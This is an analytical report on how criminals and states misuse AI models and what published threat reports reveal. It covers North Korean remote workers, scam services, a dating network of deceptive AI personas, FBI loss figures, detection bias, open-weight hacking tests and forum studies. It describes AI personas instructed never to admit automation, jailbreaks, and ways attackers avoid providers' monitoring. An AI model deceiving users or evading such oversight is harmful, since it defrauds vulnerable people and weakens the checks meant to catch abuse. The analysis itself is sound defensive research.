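In another kind of fraud, North Koreans use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies and send their pay to the regime. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that these workers used Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. About 61% of their use of Claude was for building the parts of websites that users see, 26% was for other programming and scripting, and 10% was for interview preparation. Around 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job.

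Anthropic concluded that the North Korean workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. Some of them needed help with very basic tasks, which is stronger evidence of dependence than heavy use alone. If Anthropic is right, AI greatly increased what these workers could do. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send, and AI would remove much of that limit.

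Anthropic also expected each worker to be able to hold several jobs at once, which would multiply their income, but it did not report how many jobs the workers had. It cited an FBI assessment that these schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a figure that covers all such workers, with or without AI. Employers received some work for this money, so not all of it was a loss to them, and the more serious harm is that the salaries help pay for weapons.

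### Services for other criminals

Some criminals use AI to build products they sell to other criminals. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. The users were the scammers, so the number of victims could be much higher or lower than 10,000.

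Another actor used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked whether stolen credit cards still worked and resold them. A third used Claude to help build a service selling synthetic identities, meaning invented people who can pass as real customers. A fourth used it to sort data stolen from people's computers into profiles of possible victims.

Anthropic did not report earnings for any of these businesses. They matter partly because one capable developer can supply many less capable scammers. Shutting down such a service could therefore disrupt many scams at once. But banning the Telegram bot from Claude would not shut it down, because it also offered other companies' models.

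### A dating network that was three-quarters AI

The largest conversation-based scam in the published cases is a dating-app network that Anthropic reported in September 2026. A China-based studio ran more than 20 apps, mainly for American users. It advertised them as fully human, but about 75% of the profiles in a user's feed were AI personas run by Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

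That is up to 94 messages for each person. If a worker could write one message a minute, sending all the messages would take about 39,000 hours, or roughly 280 people working ten hours a day for the whole two weeks. This is a rough guide to the labour saved, because a studio that had to pay for all those hours would probably have sent fewer messages.

The other 25% of profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Another AI model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. Because AI did most of the writing, the studio mainly needed these people for things that Claude could not do, such as appearing live on video, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real too.

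Unlike the Cambodian scams, the network sold users coins to continue matching and chatting, so the studio could profit from the conversations without asking for anyone's savings. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated, and they stayed in character even in some exchanges where users disclosed serious illness or distress. Anthropic did not report the studio's revenue or how many of the 25,000 people paid.

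### How cheaper conversation affects yield

A scam's yield is the money it brings in per unit of effort, such as an hour of work or a dollar spent. AI can increase yield by helping scammers persuade more targets to pay, get more from each victim or reduce effort. Reducing effort can also change whom scammers consider worth pursuing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers have a list of 1,000 richer people, who would each lose $2,000 if the scam worked, and 10,000 poorer people, who would each lose $200. If 1% of each group falls for it, the scammers take in an average of $20 per richer target and $2 per poorer one, before costs. If each conversation costs $6 in wages, only the richer people are profitable to target. If AI reduces that cost to $1, all 11,000 people are.

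| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conversation per target | $6 | $1 |
| Targets worth pursuing | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 110 |
| Takings | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Costs | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Profit | $14,000 | $29,000 |
| Yield per dollar of costs | $3.33 | $3.64 |

The scam is no more convincing than before, but it has eleven times as many victims. Yield rises by only 9%, because the poorer targets bring in less for each dollar spent on them. Measuring AI's effect by yield alone would miss the 100 new victims, most of whom are probably among the people least able to afford the loss.

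This example unrealistically assumes that finding targets is free. If advertising added $2 per target, a poorer target would cost $3 and bring in only $2, so the group would ignore poorer people even with AI. Instead, AI would increase its profit from the same ten victims. How much AI widens a scam's pool of targets therefore depends partly on the cost of reaching people, which AI may not reduce. OpenAI judged that a scam's method of distribution significantly affects its success, however much AI the scammers use. "Date Bait" fits this judgment, since its operators paid for ads and aimed them at men with expensive tastes.

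### Why threat reports rarely show yield

Measuring AI's effect on a scam's yield requires figures for its takings and costs, and a baseline to compare them with. AI companies rarely see the takings because victims pay through banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and digital wallets. Threat reports also seldom include how many people worked on a scam or for how long.

Scammers sometimes share financial details with AI models. The "Date Bait" group had ChatGPT analyse its accounts and write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of what they could take in the final payment. Because these values are estimates, they are better evidence of how the group ran its business than of what it earned.

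Banks have the opposite problem, because they can see a payment but usually can't tell whether AI helped write the messages that led to it. Combining the two kinds of record would help more than either side publishing more of its own. Companies already share leads about scammers' accounts, as WhatsApp did with its tip about the Poipet network, and similar cooperation over payments could show how much scammers made through those accounts.

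Cases in which hackers steal data and extort the owner are a partial exception because investigators may find the ransom note, but the note shows only what the criminal demanded.

### Whether people use ChatGPT more to spot scams than to run them

When OpenAI reports on fraud, it often also reports how much people use ChatGPT to spot scams. In October 2025 it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. People can paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from September 2025, estimated that these checks account for around 15 million messages a month.

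The ratio's units are unclear. The newsletter compared people protecting themselves with attempts by scammers, while OpenAI's account of an event that October compared interactions with attempts. These could give very different ratios, since one scammer may send thousands of prompts and a worried person may send two. Both accounts also left out "up to", which made an upper estimate sound like a typical one.

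Scam use is also harder to count than scam checking. Someone checking whether a message is a scam has no reason to hide it, but a scammer who asks for a translation looks like any other customer. OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, so the true ratio of checking to scam use is probably lower.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A scammer can send one AI-written text to thousands of phones, while a check usually protects one person, who might have ignored the message anyway. To compare the two, OpenAI would need to know how many people would have paid a scammer without the check, and how many paid because AI made a scam more convincing or allowed it to reach them.

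The figure does show that many people find ChatGPT useful for spotting scams. OpenAI also said that the model had correctly identified scams from every operation in its October report, though it did not say how often the model was wrong. But older Americans seem to use AI less for this. In a poll that OpenAI cited, 16% of them had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36% of all adults. Yet Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, more than any other age group.

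### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI reported AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures, which it had not done for 2023 or 2024. It counted 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
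| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

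The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI at all, so these losses don't measure how much AI added to fraud. The count could include someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" fund, even if the scammers never used a model, and would leave out someone who spent months talking to a well-translated fake lover and never suspected that a model was involved. The 2% share for romance scams looks especially doubtful because the scammers in the published cases routinely used AI.

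The FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved, and argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses demonstrates this. The conclusion is probably right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because some of those scams may have involved no AI.

AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams cause unusually large losses, and they made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Comparisons within each type of scam don't show a consistent effect of AI on the loss per victim. The average loss to investment scams was $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall, while the average loss to romance scams was about $30,000 in AI-related complaints and $40,000 overall.

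A much larger estimate is also based on the FBI's data. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) covered a report in which the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The association was trying to account for the many victims who never contact the FBI. Its estimates for all online crime and for AI-enabled fraud are each about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so it appears to have multiplied both by the same number. That may be a reasonable correction for unreported crime, but it leaves AI's share of losses the same as in the FBI's data.

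The FBI's next annual report should allow the first comparison of AI-related losses between years. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. Complaints about things a victim can notice, such as a cloned voice on the phone, would be easier to compare. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to scams that imitated a loved one in distress. Translation, the most common use of AI in the Cambodian cases, is much harder for victims to notice, so better evidence of it would probably have to come from the scammers' own records.

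## Which attempts are detected and which are published

A published case of AI misuse is one that a company noticed and decided to write about. Nobody has a list of the rest, so judging the threat from published cases means working out how they are likely to differ from the attempts that companies missed or did not publish.

### Four filters

Four things have to happen before an AI company publishes a case. The actor has to use a model that the company monitors, the company's systems have to flag the activity, someone has to investigate it, and the company has to write it up. The chance that an attempt becomes a published case is the product of four chances:

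chance of publication = *m* × *f* × *i* × *w*

Here *m* is the chance that the actor uses a monitored model, *f* is the chance that an attempt on such a model is flagged, *i* is the chance that a flagged attempt is investigated, and *w* is the chance that an investigated attempt is written up. If these were 80%, 25%, 10% and 5%, one attempt in 1,000 would become a published case.

The published record can be misleading because the chance of publication differs from one kind of actor to another. If every kind of attempt had the same chance, even one as low as one in 1,000, the published cases would be a small but fair sample. Differences in *m*, *f* and *i* cause detection bias, because companies notice and understand some kinds of attempt more often than others. Differences in *w* cause publication bias, because companies choose which detected cases to publish.

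| Filter | More likely to end up in the record | Less likely to end up in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Using a monitored model | People who want the strongest models with the least effort | Actors who can run a model on their own computers |
| Being flagged | People who make openly harmful requests or reveal who they are | People whose requests look like ordinary work, or who use someone else's account |
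| Being investigated | Actors who resemble a known group, or whom an outsider reports | Small-time offenders, and accounts that software bans automatically |
| Being written up | New, striking or state-linked operations | Routine, unresolved or sensitive cases |

### Models that nobody monitors

Misuse of open-weight models is probably the largest gap in the record. As AISI pointed out, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to a model, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights. People with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The lack of monitoring also benefits organisations that want to work with private data without sending it to an AI company.

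How much this gap matters depends on how capable the unmonitored models are. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and proprietary models on a common scale of general ability. On the day its weights came out, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

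No publicly available proprietary model had matched K3.1 Pro's score before about 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's September report covers misuse up to the end of August. So anyone with enough computing power can now run K3.1 Pro unobserved, and it scores higher than any public model whose misuse the report describes.

#### How well Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack

A high general score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is equally good at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint tests of the previous version by the British and American institutes. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting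 any of this work.

K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, at least on Moonshot's own test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that it solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for K3. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model gets the program's source code and a hint, and has to write an attack that lets it run any code on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

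This test is probably easier than the governments' tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never gained that level of control. The most capable models did so about 20 times. The 81% suggests that K3.1 Pro is a large improvement on K3, which could already occasionally take over a small, undefended network by itself, but it doesn't show that K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models at hacking.

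Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing security-related material from two stages of training. A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, 9.5 percentage points more than the version with them. As Maier noted, companies rarely publish such a comparison, and this one shows a modest effect. The cuts probably made even less difference to what attackers can get, because attackers could instead use a rival open model from DeepSeek. Constantin also reported that, by Moonshot's count, this model had solved 85.7% of the tasks.

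Few individuals could run K3.1 Pro at home, because it is an improved version of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, which needs a lot of expensive hardware. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them if it chose to. A government or a large company can run the model privately, so monitoring is weakest for the actors with the most resources.

#### Whether serious actors use unmonitored models

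Some actors apparently avoid models that AI companies monitor. The Chinese police unit behind the "cyber special operations" reported using mostly local models. But two other groups of operators in China used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy, and OpenAI said it could not determine why they hadn't used Chinese models. Convenience and quality are possible reasons. These cases show that some actors accept the risk of being watched, but not how many avoid it, because only those who accept it appear in an AI company's records.

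Anthropic got an accidental glimpse of people who had chosen other models when it found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Moonshot's model Kimi whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers who thought they were using DeepSeek were building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

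These users are not a random sample of the two companies' customers. DeepSeek, for example, picked out people who used certain coding tools. But the users presumably did not expect an American company to see their work, and their requests suggest that a good deal of state surveillance work uses models that American providers normally can't observe.

### Which users are easy to flag

Many of the people in threat reports made themselves easy to catch. The Iranian propagandists named their employers, and the Cambodian scam worker identified as a "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Operators of the campaign against American data centres uploaded a report to ChatGPT that described, among other things, how to set up social media accounts that would avoid detection. They had thought carefully about Facebook's monitoring but apparently much less about OpenAI's.

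More careful people might ask for the same help without giving any of this away. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk actors among Anthropic's banned accounts were "not always the loudest or the most prolific". Many looked ordinary if judged only by the type and number of techniques they used. Anthropic caught these actors, but others like them may have gone unnoticed.

Stolen accounts also hide the people who use them. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of three things that criminals gain from stolen access, along with something to sell and free computing power. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Actors can also divide their work between sessions or providers. OpenAI found that they don't always use just one AI model, so each company may see only a part of the work that looks harmless.

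Privacy limits what providers can look for. AI companies have offered some business customers contracts that keep their prompts and outputs from being stored. Software can still check these requests as they arrive, but investigators who become suspicious later have little history to search. Closer monitoring would reduce privacy for all users, most of whom are doing nothing wrong. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on contained login details and internal company documents, and Anthropic could see them only because someone had sent them without the customers' knowledge.

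Providers catch some skilled attackers as well as amateurs, because skill at hacking is different from skill at hiding. Some of the most capable groups are conspicuous. GTG-1002, for example, sent requests faster than a person could type them. Agents also leave the provider a fuller record, which may have made some skilled attackers easier to catch than an amateur who asks a chatbot three vague questions.

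### Which flagged accounts get a closer look

An AI company can ban an account without learning what its owner was doing. Most accounts behind the dating apps that used Claude to imitate real people came through Chinese networks that resell access. Anthropic wrote that its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. Those measures rely on signs such as false registrations, so they may end a scam without anyone discovering it, and the scam then goes unreported.

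Investigators have limited time, and outside information affects how they spend it. Researchers who track Wagner led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Investigators would be less likely to look into a similar operation in a country that no research group watches. Anthropic found LKM's news sites through investigations already under way into influence operations in the region.

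After most of its influence operation cases, Anthropic built new detection methods based on how the operation had behaved. This makes the company better at finding operations that resemble those it has already found, so the record can start to look more uniform than attempts really are.

### What companies choose to write about

Published cases tend to be unusual, as Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 report. In Anthropic's data on banned accounts, fewer than 1% of the actors that Verizon analysed had a high or critical risk score. A reader who knew only the published case studies would overestimate how common spies, professional extortionists and missile engineers are among users.

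Companies also leave things out for good reason, since a full account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next person do it. Anthropic included only a small sample of the methods that rival labs used to copy Claude's reasoning, and gave some technical details about the dating apps only to Apple and Google. Some cases may go entirely unpublished for similar reasons, but outsiders can't tell how many.

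#### The missing strongest models

Only one of Anthropic's September 2026 cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was about illicit distillation. This could mean that the safeguards on these models work, and Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable is some evidence for that.

There was also less opportunity to misuse these models. Mythos 5 and its preview version weren't open to the general public. Claude Fable 5 was released on about 9 June 2026, according to Raschka, so it was available for less than three of the nine months that the report covers, and investigations take time. People may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing. The absence of cases is mildly reassuring about the first few months, but it would be much more reassuring if it continued for a year.

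### How the filters can distort the record

In an example with invented numbers, people make 1,000 attempts to misuse monitored models, 200 of them by skilled people. The provider detects (flags and investigates) 50% of the unskilled attempts but only 5% of the skilled ones. It then publishes all the skilled cases it detected, but only eight of the unskilled ones.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Skilled share |
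|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Detected | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Published | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Not detected | 190 | 400 | 32% |

One in five attackers is skilled. Someone inside the company who saw all 410 detected cases would think the share was about one in 40, because skilled attackers are detected less often. Someone who read only the 18 published cases would think it was more than half, because detected cases are more likely to be published when the attacker is skilled.

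There is one skilled attempt for every four unskilled ones, so the odds that an attempt is skilled start at 0.25. Skilled attempts are ten times less likely to be detected, which reduces the odds to 0.025 among detected attempts. Once detected, they are 50 times more likely to be published, which raises the odds to 1.25, so 56% of published cases are skilled. If the company published 40 of the unskilled cases instead of eight, the two biases would cancel out, because skilled cases would be 10 of the 50 published, or 20%, which is their share of all attempts. But that would be luck, and readers couldn't tell it had happened.

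Readers can't infer from the published cases how many skilled attempts escaped detection, either. If instead only 20 of the 1,000 attempts were skilled and the provider detected half of all attempts, it would again find ten skilled ones, along with 490 unskilled ones. If it again published all ten and eight of the others, the public would see the same mix of 18 cases, but only ten skilled attempts would have escaped detection, instead of 190.

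Attempts on unmonitored models make the problem worse. If skilled attackers in the first example made another 300 attempts using open-weight models on their own computers, 500 of the 1,300 attempts (38%) would be skilled, but the company's own figures would not change.

### Two arguments about the unseen cases

Some readers find the published reports reassuring because most of the attempts in them are unoriginal, while others infer that the attackers who weren't caught must be worse. Both conclusions assume something about cases that nobody has seen.

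#### "Reported attempts are mostly unoriginal, so the threat is modest"

Written out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. The reported attempts mostly use methods that defenders already know.
2. The unreported attempts are similar.
3. Attempts that use known methods do only modest harm.
4. Therefore, the threat from the misuse of AI is modest.

OpenAI's 2025 findings support the first premise well. After the much more serious attacks of 2026, Anthropic still wrote that none of its cyber cases had depended on an entirely new technique. Publication bias strengthens this finding. Anthropic was looking for novel cases to publish, so it would probably have included any entirely new technique it caught, unless describing it was too dangerous.

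The second premise is much weaker. Detection systems learn partly from past cases, so they are likely to be worse at recognising original attempts. In the first example, there are 190 skilled attackers among the 590 undetected attempts, but an analyst who assumed that undetected attempts were like detected ones would expect about 14.

The third premise conflicts with the cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates did great damage, and their attacks mostly began with stolen passwords and keys, one of the oldest ways into a network. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". So the conclusion would not follow even if every unseen attempt were as unoriginal as the reported ones.

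#### "Reported attempts are alarming, so the unseen ones are worse"

The opposite argument usually goes like this:

1. Some of the reported attempts are alarming.
2. AI companies catch careless attackers more often than careful ones.
3. Careful attackers do more harm than careless ones.
4. Therefore, the unseen attempts are worse than the reported ones.

The first premise is plainly true, and the second is plausible, though conspicuous groups such as GTG-1002 are exceptions. But even with all three premises, the conclusion follows only if the reported cases are typical of those the companies caught, and Anthropic has said they aren't.

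In the first example, about 32% of undetected attempts are skilled, compared with 2.4% of detected attempts and 56% of published ones. Undetected attempts are therefore worse, on average, than those the company catches, but less bad than those the public reads about. Readers who extrapolate from the company's most striking cases, such as GTG-1002, can overestimate how dangerous undetected attackers are.

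"Worse" could also refer to the single worst attempt. If detection is unrelated to how much harm a skilled attacker does, there is a 95% chance that the most harmful one is among the 190 who escaped rather than the ten who were caught. This version of the argument is much stronger, but it depends on the 5% detection rate. In the alternative example, where the company detects half of the skilled attackers, the chance is only 50%.

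The third premise is doubtful too, because hiding has drawbacks. An attacker who avoids monitored models may have to use a weaker one, and one who sends only a few requests gets less work out of an agent. Some kinds of harm are also hard to hide. Extortionists have to contact their victims and often publish stolen files to pressure them, while spies do best if nobody finds out. The argument is therefore more convincing for espionage than for extortion.

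Both arguments depend on how likely AI companies are to catch a skilled attacker, which can't be inferred from the published cases. The reassuring argument is weaker because its third premise is false whatever the detection rate. The alarming argument is reasonable as a case that some serious operations have gone unnoticed, particularly operations by states that can run good models privately, but it doesn't show that the typical unseen attempt is worse than the reported cases.

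### What publishers stand to gain

AI companies benefit more from publishing some cases than others. A report that Claude helped one person attack dozens of organisations also advertises Claude's abilities, and the ban at the end advertises Anthropic's safety work. A company can also publish only the operations it knows about, and by then it has usually stopped the use of its models in them, so its defences may look better than they are.

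The reports also serve policy goals. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI presented its October 2025 report as part of "promoting democratic AI" and pointed to its submission to the White House. OpenAI's public policy newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, promoted the February 2026 report with the claim that readers who still measured China's influence operations by likes and retweets were "missing the point".

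That is partly fair, since harassment can do harm without an audience. But OpenAI's investigators themselves used views and engagement to judge the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and concluded that it did not appear to have had much impact. The newsletter alone would give readers a more alarming picture than the report.

#### Cases in which the publisher is also a target

A company's conflict of interest is greatest when it reports on people who acted against it. In June 2026, OpenAI described Chinese accounts that criticised data centres, which OpenAI needs, and others that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called the claim about user data "entirely false". It may well be false, but OpenAI was judging its own security and published no evidence that outsiders could check.

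Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest over distillation. All seven labs it accused in September 2026 are Chinese, and most compete with it directly. The accusations that Moonshot and DeepSeek gave customers Claude's answers under their own names are especially damaging to those companies. Anthropic also argued that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, which gives governments a reason to restrict its competitors.

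That argument could still be right, and the accusations may be accurate, but it is harder to judge whether the list of culprits is complete. Perhaps only Chinese labs ran such campaigns, but Anthropic would probably find a Chinese lab more easily than an American one that did the same thing from an ordinary business account. This is because Anthropic treats use from countries where it offers no service, including China, as a sign of possible abuse.

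#### The case for their good faith

The strongest evidence that the companies report in good faith is how much they publish that doesn't help them. OpenAI, for example, had an obvious reason to exaggerate the campaigns against AI infrastructure and against itself, but it reported that they had hardly spread.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude had done most of the engineering for Lakana 360, Mali's surveillance platform, and had helped a team build missiles. It also admitted that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had succeeded. Critics and regulators can use these admissions against the company. A company interested only in its reputation could have banned the accounts and said nothing, and very few people would have known.

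The companies also do things that make sense mainly if they want to stop misuse. They give competitors tips, say when their confidence is low, and publish indicators that other investigators can check. These are good reasons to believe most of the individual facts in their reports, especially those that make the publisher look worse.

Good faith doesn't remove publication bias. A company can describe 18 cases honestly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the other 392. The most embarrassing cases are the easiest to leave out, and nobody outside the company could tell from the published record whether they had been left out.

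Moonshot has the same mixed interests in describing K3.1 Pro. The company wants credit for reducing the model's hacking ability, but it also wants customers to know how capable the model is. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model as matching or approaching the strongest proprietary ones. Yet the company also published the 90.5% and 81% figures, which show that its precaution achieved little.

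### Counts and sampling rules that would help

The most useful addition to a threat report would be a denominator, the total from which the company chose its cases. For each period and area of harm, an AI company could publish:

- how many accounts it flagged, investigated and banned, and how many separate actors it thinks were behind them
- how many cases began with its own systems, its investigators or an outside tip
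- how much activity its systems checked, so that readers can tell growth in misuse from growth in the service
- the rule it used to decide which cases to write up

Counts like these reveal nothing about individual users. They would also help readers interpret trends. For example, the rise in riskier accounts among those Anthropic banned could partly come from better detection.

#### Choosing some cases at random

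Random selection would remove most of the publication bias. Suppose the company in the first example chose its eight unskilled cases by lottery and said so. Each would then represent 50 unskilled cases (400 ÷ 8), while each of the 10 skilled cases would represent only itself. A reader could add 8 × 50 to 10 to get the full 410 detected cases and see that 2.4% were skilled.

Including every serious case and a random sample of the rest would work better than a purely random sample, because serious cases are rare. If the company drew 100 of its 410 cases at random, it would have about a 6% chance of missing all ten skilled ones. Companies could still describe the striking cases at length and give each random one a line in a table.

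#### Estimating what detection misses

Even a perfect sample of detected cases doesn't show how many went undetected. To estimate that number, a company could hire testers to imitate attackers of different skill levels, without telling its detection team, and count how many the team catches at each level. If the team catches 5% of the skilled testers and has found ten real skilled attackers, there were probably about 200 skilled attackers in total (10 ÷ 0.05).

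Such an estimate would be rough. If the true detection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the ten cases could represent anywhere from 100 to 500 attackers. Hired testers may also behave differently from real criminals, who have more time and more to lose. But defenders would still know much more than they do now.

A provider can also estimate its detection rate from outside tips. Suppose journalists and other companies report 20 operations, and the provider finds that it had already caught five. If the tips are a fair sample of the operations on its service, it catches about a quarter of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

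Anthropic reported that two of its nine influence cases began with tips, but this calculation also requires the number of tips that concerned actors it had already banned. The result would apply best to influence operations, since journalists can find fake news sites much more easily than they can find a spy reading somebody's email.

#### The risk of helping attackers

Publishing detection rates could encourage attackers. Someone who learned that a provider caught only 5% of skilled attackers might decide to try, and a breakdown by type of misuse would show where the defences were weakest. Companies could reduce this risk by publishing the figures late and in broad ranges, or by giving the details only to a government institute that could check them. Publishing the total number of bans and the rule for choosing cases would carry much less risk, so this concern is not a good reason to withhold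 them.

None of these measures would count attackers who run Kimi K3.1 Pro or a similar model on their own servers. Evidence about them has to come from their victims, organisations that investigate break-ins, or the attackers' mistakes.

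## What evidence from outside the AI companies shows

Breach investigators, malware analysts, researchers who read criminal forums, and journalists can all find misuse of AI without seeing any prompts. They provide most of the evidence about attackers who run models on their own computers, and outsiders can use their findings to check what AI companies report, although each group also misses things.

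| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Breach investigations | What attackers did in a victim's network and what they took | Failed attempts, victims who never noticed, and whether a person or a model chose each step |
| Malware samples | What a program can do, including whether it contacts a model | Who wrote it, why, and whether it infected anyone |
| Criminal forums | What ordinary criminals buy, sell and complain about | Spies, private groups and people who keep quiet |
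| Journalists and civil society | Money, employers and local connections | Operations with no leaks and no researchers nearby |

Because these gaps differ, agreement between two kinds of source is stronger evidence than extra cases from one company. Suppose that even if attacks by agents hadn't risen, there would be a 30% chance that an AI company's records showed a rise, because the company had become better at spotting agents. Ten more cases from the same company wouldn't lower that 30%, since better detection would have produced them too. If breach investigators also have a 30% chance of wrongly finding a rise, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both make the mistake is 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

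The calculation fails if the two sources share information. For example, Verizon's analysis of attackers' techniques used Anthropic's data on banned accounts, so it isn't independent evidence about those accounts, although Verizon's own breach records are.

### What ordinary criminals do with AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines how people on cybercrime forums use AI. Its title names two possible futures. A "stand-alone complex" would be a ready-made system that runs a criminal business almost by itself. In the "vibercrime" future, AI would make programming easier but leave the business of cybercrime much as it was.

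The study first appeared in March 2026. It used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

Software sorted these threads into topics, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics. An AI model running on their own computers picked the rest because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

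The model's selection would have been badly misleading by itself because it was full of long conversations about AI coding, while the random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

#### Mostly spam and small-time fraud

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Experienced programmers used chatbots to fix errors and look things up, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little out of chatbots. They often couldn't tell which part of the generated code was broken, and they could already get ready-made attack scripts free or cheaply.

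Forum users had more success with low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated. They filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and made e-books to sell. AI also helped with romance scams and the sale of fake sexual conversations. One user described replying to people in a cloned voice and occasionally making deepfake video calls. But these markets were crowded, and some scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to AI companions.

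Many forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but there was much less evidence that anyone found them useful. The apparent developers of one such product said it offered nothing that people couldn't get by removing the restrictions from ChatGPT. Google investigated a product called Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted model, and found that it ran on commercial AI products, including Gemini. The developers' statement and Google's investigation are both evidence that criminals mostly depend on the same models as everyone else.

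The forums also provide evidence that safeguards work to some extent. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of the AI industry and have no obvious reason to flatter it, concluded that safeguards made misuse slower and more expensive even when people eventually got past them.

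### Why the forums and the companies disagree

The companies' reports are much more alarming. In May 2026, Google described attackers moving towards the "industrial-scale application" of AI. In September of that year, Anthropic claimed that attackers no longer needed to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, summed up their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic".

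#### Timing

The original forum data ended in December 2025, before most of the attacks in Anthropic's and Google's 2026 reports. Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. They read 575 threads for the update.

They did find that from January 2026, forum users took up Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did, and that AI skills came into demand. But most of this coding was still generic work, such as building software for an illegal business. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from the tools. Other users finished projects with AI's help but couldn't make money from them. People who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative jobs and running bots.

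Timing therefore explains some of the gap, but six months of newer data did not change the main conclusion. The update can't rule out a later change, because it stopped before Google reported the six-hour password theft in September and the fully automated attacks in November.

#### Who uses open forums

The study covers forums that anyone can join. Russian spies have no reason to ask for advice there, and established criminal groups can talk in private. The researchers acknowledged that their data exclude invitation-only groups and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

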